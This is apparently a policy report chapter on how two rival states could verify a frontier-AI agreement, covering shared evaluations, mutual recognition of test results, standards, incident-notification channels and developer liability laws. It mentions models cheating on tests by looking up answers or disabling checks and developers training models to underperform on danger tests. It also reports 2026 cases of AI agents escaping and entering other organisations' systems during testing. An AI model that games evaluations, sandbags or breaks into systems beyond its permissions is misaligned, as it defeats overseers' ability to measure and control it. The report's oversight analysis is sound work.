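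Fixed tests are also easy to prepare for. Training a model on the same format can raise its score, even without the actual questions. Some models also cheat by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that they would otherwise fail. When the test checks whether a model has crossed a danger line, though, A's developers would be more tempted to train the model to do badly on it while keeping the ability.

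Experts who adapt to the model are harder to prepare for because they can follow up a partial answer, change tools or try a different language. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, they ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests". This probably covered more than running the same tests twice, but it gave the institutes fewer comparable results. If one team fails with a model and another succeeds with a different one, the outcomes may reflect differences between the teams rather than the models.

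Failures by different teams are comparable only if the teams had similar skills, access and time. These conditions matter less for successes, because one reproducible success is enough to place a model above the threshold.

A and B could use both kinds of test for different purposes. A fixed set of private questions would let them compare scores between developers. They would replace some of the questions each year and run an old open model on both sets as a reference. If it scored 70 per cent on the old set and 60 on the new one, they would know that the new set was harder and would not mistake lower scores for weaker models. Experts from both states would then spend an agreed number of hours testing each model. A model that scored below the line on the fixed questions but crossed it in the experts' thirtieth hour would count as above the line.

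## Making evaluations count in other countries

Even if their tests are comparable, state B would have to repeat all of state A's testing unless it accepted results from a laboratory in A. Two states can arrange such acceptance in four ways, or combine several.

| Arrangement | What A and B agree on | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Which models need tests, where the danger line is and what follows from crossing it | How strictly each state enforces the rules |
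| Shared technical standard | How to run a test and report the score | Whether the test is compulsory, and which scores are acceptable |
| Equivalence | That each state's own rules give about the same level of safety | The rules, tests and paperwork |
| Mutual recognition | That each state accepts test results or certificates from the other | What each state does with them |

B can recognise A's test result, such as that a model solved 12 of 200 tasks, or A's certificate, such as one stating that the model is below the danger line. B still judges what the result means if it accepts only the result, but leaves that judgement to A if it accepts the certificate. The rewritten clause 2 gives A and B identical rules and a shared method, but does not settle whose laboratory runs the test.

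Recognition also needs institutions. A standards body writes down the method. An accreditation body inspects laboratories to confirm that they have the staff, equipment and records to follow it. In proficiency tests, several laboratories measure the same object and an organiser compares their results. The parties need a way to withdraw recognition from a laboratory that fails, or from a state that lets it carry on.

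Organisers of proficiency tests often score each laboratory with

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / accepted spread

and treat a z beyond 3 in either direction as a failure. In the joint test of Llama-3.1, if the American mathematics score of 96.4 were the reference and the accepted spread were 2 points, Singapore's first score of 89.9 would give a z of −3.25. After debugging, it would be −0.1.

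When laboratories test for dangerous abilities, the main concern is that they will miss one. Countries A and B could train a small model to do a difficult but harmless task only when a request takes an unusual form, then send it to both their laboratories without saying what it can do. A laboratory that missed the ability would not be competent to clear a frontier model. But A's laboratory could pass this test and still search less thoroughly when a model came from A.

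### Chemical safety data

The Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has all of these institutions except a common proficiency test. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes the three legal acts behind the system. The first, from 1981, obliges members to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The second, from 1989, covers the national programmes that inspect laboratories and lets a country with good reason ask about a particular laboratory in another country. The third, from 1997, opened the system to non-members.

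Inspectors from other member countries evaluate each national programme on site every ten years. According to the OECD, other countries have to accept a laboratory's data only if its country's programme has passed such an evaluation. Newcomers must first accept data from OECD countries and full participants while they set up their own inspections, and three experts then evaluate their programme. Seven non-members, including India, Brazil and Singapore, have become full participants, but China has not.

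The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry about €310 million a year after costs. Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million, so repeating the tests is expensive. The estimate depends on how much data a second country would reject without the system, which nobody can observe. The OECD relied on industry surveys, which suggested 30 per cent for industrial chemicals and 35 per cent for new pesticides and biocides.

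MAD covers data and leaves decisions to each country. A government can accept a foreign study and still ban the chemical. A and B could copy this separation, along with the practice of inspecting each other's inspectors. They could not copy the ten-year cycle, since a laboratory that could test last year's models well may be unable to test this year's. The incentives also differ, because MAD's members joined largely to avoid paying for the same test twice, whereas A might gain a military advantage from a false result.

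### What the 737 MAX showed

Aviation regulators go further and rely on one another's approvals. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how this works under a 2008 agreement between the United States and the European Union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads certification of a Boeing aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the approval against its own standards. The agencies swap roles for Airbus aircraft. Their standards are similar but not identical, and under the agreement neither has to redo the other's work.

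The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart, EASA, both approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. EASA had concentrated on the new features it knew about, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and paid too little attention to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that the software was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. Boeing had also underrated the severity of an unintended activation, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

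An international panel found that the FAA also had "inadequate awareness" of what MCAS did, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). EASA was therefore relying on a regulator that relied on the manufacturer. In an AI agreement, B could make the same mistake by asking A's regulator which parts of a new model deserved attention.

The approval rules also contributed. The original 737 dated from 1967, and regulators had to reassess only the parts that had changed or that a change affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that officials had followed this procedure, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect. Clause 2 has a similar weakness, because it requires new tests only after an agreed amount of further training. A developer could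 make ten updates, each just below that amount, without new tests. A and B should therefore add up all further training since the last full test.

After a second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and on reviewing safety-critical systems that the 2008 agreement had left to the FAA, as AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports. In a review that took more than 20 months, EASA found, among other things, that damage to one bundle of wires could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated.

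This shows that a regulator can reduce its reliance on another without ending it. It does not prove that a full European review in 2017 would have caught MCAS, because after the crashes EASA knew where to look. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had stopped the trend towards less involvement in American approvals (Infobae's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears*, 2021). In 2022 the two agencies were still working to align their procedures.

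Recognition can also come under political pressure. In January 2026 President Trump threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian-made aircraft unless Canada approved four Gulfstream models. Canada certified two Gulfstream models on 15 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Outsiders would wonder whether the threat changed the decision, although the timing does not show that it did. Rival states would have far more reason to suspect each other's certificates.

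### Standards for AI in late 2026

AI standards have often covered how a company manages its work but not what its models can do. One example is the first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers matters such as documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. A developer could fully comply with it without checking whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

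The quality management standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU listed it in its Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Companies that follow it are now presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A companion standard on risk management was still a draft open for comment in May. Article 40 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request standards for general-purpose models, which for now have a code of practice.

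ISO and IEC already have an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and have begun work on standards for testing. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) so that others could reproduce and compare the results. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) lists the United States and China among the members of the responsible committee. ISO has since registered the project, and a working group has prepared a draft. The draft covers systems that take text and return text, so it would leave out much of what agents do with tools.

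A second ISO/IEC proposal is for evaluating language models, but it was only a preliminary item in January 2026. It excludes proprietary models, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* (2026), so it would not cover most of the frontier models that A and B want to test.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance focuses more on measuring abilities. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the August draft helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one test for everybody. That helps a hospital choose software, but two laboratories that each built their own test would struggle to compare scores. NIST's AI testing centre also works with other agencies to assess models' abilities in cyber, chemical and biological domains, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). These assessments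 address the danger directly, but they are a government activity and not a published standard.

In China, the standards committee TC260 added loss of control to its list of AI risks in September 2025. One of its draft standards sorts AI applications into five security levels, based on the strictest criterion that applies (China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*). Another draft, on how AI agents handle data, would require two people to verify some high-impact operations (SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). The committee's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May (Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026). B could not learn what the underlying model can do from an application's security level or from controls on its data.

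Standards are moving from management towards testing, though the newer work is mostly drafts and voluntary guidance. None of these documents gives A and B a list of dangerous tasks and a threshold score. The July guidance from NAAIMES does not fill this gap, because it leaves out how to build an evaluation.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, proposes how to organise further work:

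1. Balance standard tests with versions suited to particular languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test systems throughout their life, including after release.
3. Train qualified examiners, explain results clearly and protect companies' secrets.
4. Adapt tests to the technology and to each company's role, since a developer and a company that builds on its model need different ones.
5. Develop tests through a process that is open to many groups and uses existing work.

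The article argues that governments can share test methods even if only some make the tests compulsory, which supports a shared technical standard without identical rules. However, the roadmap does not settle when one government should accept another's results, which is the harder question for A and B. Research on that question has also concentrated on friendly countries. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) draws on more than 50 interviews about independent evaluation in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the UK, but none in China.

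### Slow, written by incumbents and full of foreign values

Europe's experience supports the objection that standards are slow. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up delayed drafts. If a draft does well in the public comment stage, the two bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first standard still took legal effect only in October 2026, after the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

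States A and B could reduce the delay by standardizing only the parts that change slowly, such as how to keep logs, mark answers and accredit laboratories. A small technical committee could then replace tasks and adjust budgets every few months. This would work only if neither state could block every change, so the agreement would need a default, such as using the stricter of two proposed tests until the committee agreed.

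Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, and may shape the standards to suit themselves. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned transparency and the range of experts in the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. The complaint does not prove bias. Excluding companies would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, and the OECD lists strong industry support among the reasons for the success of its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. Between rival states, incumbents also check each other to some extent, because each state's developers would like strict tests for the other's models. But developers on both sides might still agree on a test that all their models would pass.

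The third objection is that an international standard may carry one country's values abroad. The Chinese draft's risk categories include "cognition" and ethics, where two governments could easily disagree about what counts as harm. The United States also treats this work as a contest of interests, not only as science. NIST wrote in February 2026 that its testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the institutes' network. A and B can avoid much of this by standardising less. They can agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon even if they disagree about acceptable speech. Recognising data also requires less agreement than recognising certificates, because each state can still apply its own values to the result.

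### Could B accept A's test of A's own model?

B could readily accept A's finding that A's own model is above the danger line. A might exaggerate to impress B, but under clause 2 that would mainly make it harder for A to release the model.

A clean result needs more support. B could have the sealed clusters rerun a random sample of the logged attempts to confirm that the tested model gave the recorded answers. The planted-ability test described above would show whether A's laboratory could find hidden abilities. Neither check would show that the laboratory had tried hard with this model, so B would have to repeat the full test on some models itself.

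The share of A's models that B must retest depends on what A gains by cheating. Suppose B's own test has an 80 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous model that A has wrongly cleared, and B has no other way to find out. In the earlier example, with G = 4 and L = 6, B needed a 40 per cent chance of detection, so it would have to retest half of A's models (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). With G = 20 and the same L, it would need a chance of about 77 per cent, so it would have to retest 96 per cent of them. Recognising A's results would then save B almost no work on the models that mattered most. In either case, B should choose which models to retest only after A has submitted its results.

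B would also be less able than EASA was to act on its doubts. EASA could ban the 737 MAX from European airspace without the FAA's agreement. If B stopped recognising A's laboratory, A could still release the model at home, and people could use it to attack B over the internet. The agreement should therefore make a valid test a condition of release in both states, so that a model whose test is no longer recognised cannot be released until it has been retested. B could first withdraw recognition from one laboratory, and extend the withdrawal to all of A's laboratories only if A failed to fix the problem.

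This suggests an arrangement closer to the chemical system than to the aviation one. B would accept A's data under agreed conditions, keep the right to retest, and judge for itself whether the model was below the threshold. A would have the same rights over B's models.

### Tests that neither state wants to show

Recognition is harder for tests of biological and cyber danger, because B cannot judge a test it has not seen, and sharing it carries risks. A list of difficult questions about pathogens could show a weapons programme which steps experts consider hardest. A cyber test might contain unfixed software flaws or reveal what A's intelligence agencies can do.

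One option is a shared protocol with private questions. A and B would agree on the topics, format, marking and number of questions, and each would write its own set. They would run the same open models on both sets, as they did when they replaced old questions, and then put the danger line lower on the harder set. This comparison would be less reliable at the top of the scale, because open models may fail nearly all of the hardest questions. A could also choose topics in which it knew its own model was weak.

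Exchanging evaluators would deal with that problem better. Biologists from B could work in A's laboratory, follow up partial answers and notice if A's staff gave up early. But they would learn how A gets the most out of its models, and A would learn which questions B considered important. Each state would probably send people who knew enough to test the model but didn't know the details of their state's defence programmes, which might exclude some of its best experts.

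In a jointly run test, both states would load questions into a sealed computer next to the model and receive only the scores. This protects the questions best, but neither state would notice a mistake like the wrong file name that spoiled attempts in the cyber exercise. Each state would therefore have to debug its questions on an open model before sealing them.

The best choice probably differs between the two dangers. For cyber attacks, A and B could together build simulated networks with invented flaws and discard them after each round. Evaluators from both states could then watch the whole test without learning about real targets. For biology, they could openly share harmless tasks that need similar skills and keep the dangerous questions for the sealed computer. If, compared with earlier models, A's model did well on the harmless tasks but badly on the secret questions, B would have a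 specific reason to ask for its own biologists to take part.

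## Notification and incident channels between governments

Clause 4 requires each state to report serious incidents to the other within 72 hours. It is the easiest clause to start because it needs no meters or sealed computers, only a message from one state to the other. It is also the easiest to cheat on, because the reporting state decides what the message includes.

Diplomats call notices, contact lines and exchanges of this kind confidence-building measures. They lower the risk of misunderstanding but do not prove compliance. Unlike verification, they give a government only the other side's account, though it receives that account quickly and on the record.

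A government that has promised to report incidents loses more if it is caught hiding one. Suppose that hiding an incident saves A 2 units of embarrassment if nobody finds out. If A has no duty to report, it might lose only 1 unit if exposed, so by the earlier formula it would stay silent unless the chance of exposure was at least 67 per cent. If A has promised to report, silence is a breach. If that raises the loss to 6 units, a 25 per cent chance of exposure is enough to make A report. B still needs other sources, such as the victim, a whistleblower or its own intelligence services, to create that 25 per cent chance.

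### Hotlines, missile launches and nuclear accidents

A notification scheme works best when it specifies in advance which events require a notice, when the notice is due, which contact receives it and what it must contain. Three Cold War arrangements specified these terms to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Contact | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | Either leader's judgement that there is an emergency | None for sending, but each side must deliver messages promptly to its leader | A staffed terminal in each capital | Free text |
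| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Forthwith" | National contact points and the IAEA, around the clock | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the size of the release and protective measures |
| US-Soviet agreement on missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before the launch | A risk reduction centre in each capital | Planned date, launch area and impact area |

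During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The hotline that followed used teleprinters instead of telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, so translators did not have to rush. In June 1967, after an attack on the American ship USS Liberty during the Arab-Israeli war, Soviet commanders could see American aircraft heading for the area but could not see why. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate.

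Launch notices are more reliable than most notifications, because satellites would detect an unannounced launch. They still have to get to the people who monitor for launches. Norway notified Russia weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear command briefcase.

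States adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in response to Chernobyl, five months after the accident. The Soviet government had told its neighbours nothing for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity. But the convention leaves the notifying state to judge whether a release is significant, and it makes notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the convention required notice.

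An AI agreement could easily have the same two gaps. A state might judge its own incidents insignificant, and it would probably want to exempt its military models.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

When they met in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Washington in September, US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published separate lists of outcomes.

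ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
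| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because neither government has defined an incident. An American official could argue that a fault in an ordinary chatbot falls outside the channel, while a Chinese official could argue that the channel covers it.

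The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This is a separate measure, but an AI incident that looked like an attack could involve both. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

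In New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the pre-summit talks, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could help with clause 2, since American and Chinese testers have had no shared forum like the network of AI safety institutes. But it would not commit either side to run tests or share scores, and China's public summary did not mention testing.

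### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It reports that Trump favoured cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention the incident channel, a session of the dialogue or military decisions.

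The military part comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

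Either version would be hard to check, because "involved" could mean that an officer weighed the evidence for an hour or that someone pressed a button at the software's prompt. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xi's position sounds closer to an agreement like the one between A and B, but his call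 for coordination does not commit China to admitting inspectors. A contact line is compatible with both positions because it requires neither government to accept a limit.

### What nobody has published

The two governments have not made public, in usable form, any of the four things a notification scheme has to settle. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later this had barely changed. Bessent spoke of notifying the other side swiftly, which sets a loose deadline. However, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen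 after an alert.

Some of this may exist in private. Keeping the phone number secret would do no harm, and the governments may prefer not to publish a threshold that others could study. However, a developer needs to know what counts as a reportable incident before it can report one to its government.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also described "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, so American officials who found a Chinese model inside an American network would probably suspect an attack before a test gone wrong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even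 those. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after that year's summit. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a routine questionnaire in which developers themselves report how they follow the code.

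Any organisation may take part. Twenty did in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. No Chinese developer was among them. The questions fall into seven sections:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. How it manages them and protects its systems
3. What it publishes about its models
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents
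5. How it labels AI-generated content
6. What safety research it funds
7. How its work serves wider human interests

The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Common questions make it easier to compare companies, and staff and critics can hold a company to a procedure it has publicly described. But an incident does not trigger a report under the framework, so a developer can describe its procedure for handling incidents without ever reporting one. Developers also update the form only about once a year, which is too seldom to warn another government of anything urgent. For A and B, the framework would mainly be useful as a model for a yearly exchange about how each state's developers detect incidents.

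### Clause 4 and the intrusions of mid-2026

Within about two weeks in July and August 2026, the public learned that models from three American developers had broken into other companies' systems during testing. The first disclosure concerned OpenAI's escaped agents. Taylor also lists disclosures about Meta and about Anthropic, whose models had accessed three companies' systems. In a separate case in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

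Suppose the developers had been in state A. Whether clause 4 would have required a notice depends first on what "serious" means. If it means serious harm, A could argue that the Australian case did not qualify, since nobody had evidence that private records were exposed. If it means that a model entered a system without permission, all of these cases qualify. The second reading suits A and B better because it can take weeks to establish harm, and an escape reveals a weakness in the developer's controls even if the model does no damage.

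The 72-hour deadline also depends on when the clock starts. According to Taylor, Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents entered, had found and stopped the intruders five days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. If the clock had started when the victim noticed, A's deadline would have passed two days before its developer knew there was anything to report. If it had started when the developer made the connection, A could have complied with a notice eight days after the intrusion was over. A could obey only the second rule, but that rule rewards a developer for being slow to check its own logs.

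The duty to notify would also have fallen on A's government, which knows only what its developers tell it. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while clause 4 allows three days in total. A would need a domestic rule requiring developers to report to it in less time than it had to notify B.

The five-day gap would have been most dangerous if the victim had been in B. B's investigators would have found an intruder from A, and A's government, if asked, would have truthfully denied knowing about it. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as notices. The Australian case also shows an omission in clause 4. As written, it would have A tell its rival B about the intrusion, but not the country whose system A's model had entered.

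A more usable clause 4 might read:

1. A state must send a notice when a model from one of its developers has entered an outside system without permission or copied itself out of the developer's control, or when someone has stolen the weights of a model that clause 1 covers.
2. The first notice is due 24 hours after the developer has reason to suspect such an event, even if the cause is uncertain. A fuller report is due after 72 hours.
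3. Each state keeps an office that answers at all hours, and the two offices exchange test messages every day.
4. The notice gives the time, the systems affected, whether the model is still active, whether anyone instructed it to do what it did, and what the developer has done to stop it.
5. Either state may ask whether an intrusion came from the other's models, and must get an answer within 24 hours.
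6. Any other country whose systems were affected receives the same notice.

The fourth sentence leaves out how the model got in. That detail could be the most useful one for preventing a repeat, but it might also show B an unfixed software flaw that it could use against A. A could tell the software's maker first, and B once a fix was available.

"Reason to suspect" leaves room for argument, as any wording would. A developer could also avoid suspecting anything by keeping poor logs, so A and B would need to require logs of every test in which a model can act on other computers.

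B could still estimate how much A was leaving out. Suppose A reports 30 incidents in a year, and victims, journalists and whistleblowers independently uncover 10, of which 6 are among the 30. A seems to report about 60 per cent of its incidents, which implies about 50 in all. With only 10 cases, the true share could be from 26 to 88 per cent, and the total from 34 to 115. A would also be more likely to report incidents it expected others to discover, so 60 per cent is probably too high.

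## Accountability of developers under national law

Companies do most of what an agreement between states on frontier AI restricts, so a government that signs one can keep its promises only as far as it can control those companies. If State A agrees to tell State B about incidents, for example, it can share only those that its developers have reported or its own officials have found.

One can judge how much power a law gives by asking who must answer to whom, on what evidence and with what consequence. The evidence may be the developer's own disclosures or verification by someone else. Many AI laws require plenty of disclosure but little verification.

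### Who answers, and what it costs them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The documents setting this out, usually called safety frameworks, were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Several companies missed the deadline and faced no penalty. California, New York and the EU's code of practice now all call for a document of this kind.

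| Rules | Who must answer | To whom | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | The public | Bad publicity | Never binding |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026; models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 |
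| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
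| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal agencies | None | Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

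The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $30 billion can gain $50 million by skipping a test that its own safety framework requires. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would still be $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would be $900 million, and a 6 per cent chance of paying that would be enough to deter the developer, because the expected fine of $54 million exceeds the gain. This comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the possibility that a court counts several violations. It also assumes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose.

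Both American state laws also start at 10^26 operations, a line that better algorithms have already made too high for many frontier models.

### What the developer writes and what others check

The EU has the widest powers to check on developers. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model by the time of release. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none.

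These obligations are mostly disclosures, but the European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, obtain access to source code, and order a provider to restrict or recall a model. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the AI Act still applies to both. A company that hasn't signed the code has to show compliance in some other way.

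California relies much more on what developers write. A large developer publishes a framework, reviews it every year and sends the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Clause 2 of the example agreement does not cover internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that smaller frontier developers also publish a report before each release. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the vetoed SB 1047 had requirements that the legislature dropped, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

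Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, officials may enforce the law only against fairly egregious breaches. This seems right for false statements about test results. The Attorney General can easily notice a missing document, but can't tell a misleading one from an accurate one until somebody inside the company objects. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happened to learn of a hidden result might not qualify.

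The incident rules in California's SB 53 failed their first big test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The compute threshold is one reason for the gap. Another is that the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone falls outside that part of the definition.

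Deadlines vary as well.

| Rules | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours for most network operators after a relatively major incident |

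The rewritten clause 4 gives A 24 hours to send its first notice to B. A developer could comply fully with New York's law and still make A miss that deadline by two days. China's four-hour deadline would be fast enough, but it applies to whoever runs the affected network, so the report would come from the victim and not necessarily from the developer.

A report is also only the start of an inquiry. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the American state laws specify neither what investigation must follow an incident nor what evidence the developer must keep. If OpenAI had deleted the logs of its escaped agents the next morning, officials would have had to rely on the company's own reconstruction of events. B would be even worse off, because it would have only A's summary of the company's account.

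### Testing by consent in Washington

The federal government has technical expertise that California lacks, but it has not given itself the power to require access to models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". This period does not necessarily end with public release, although some accounts have assumed it does. The order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and its tests do not cover biology or loss of control.

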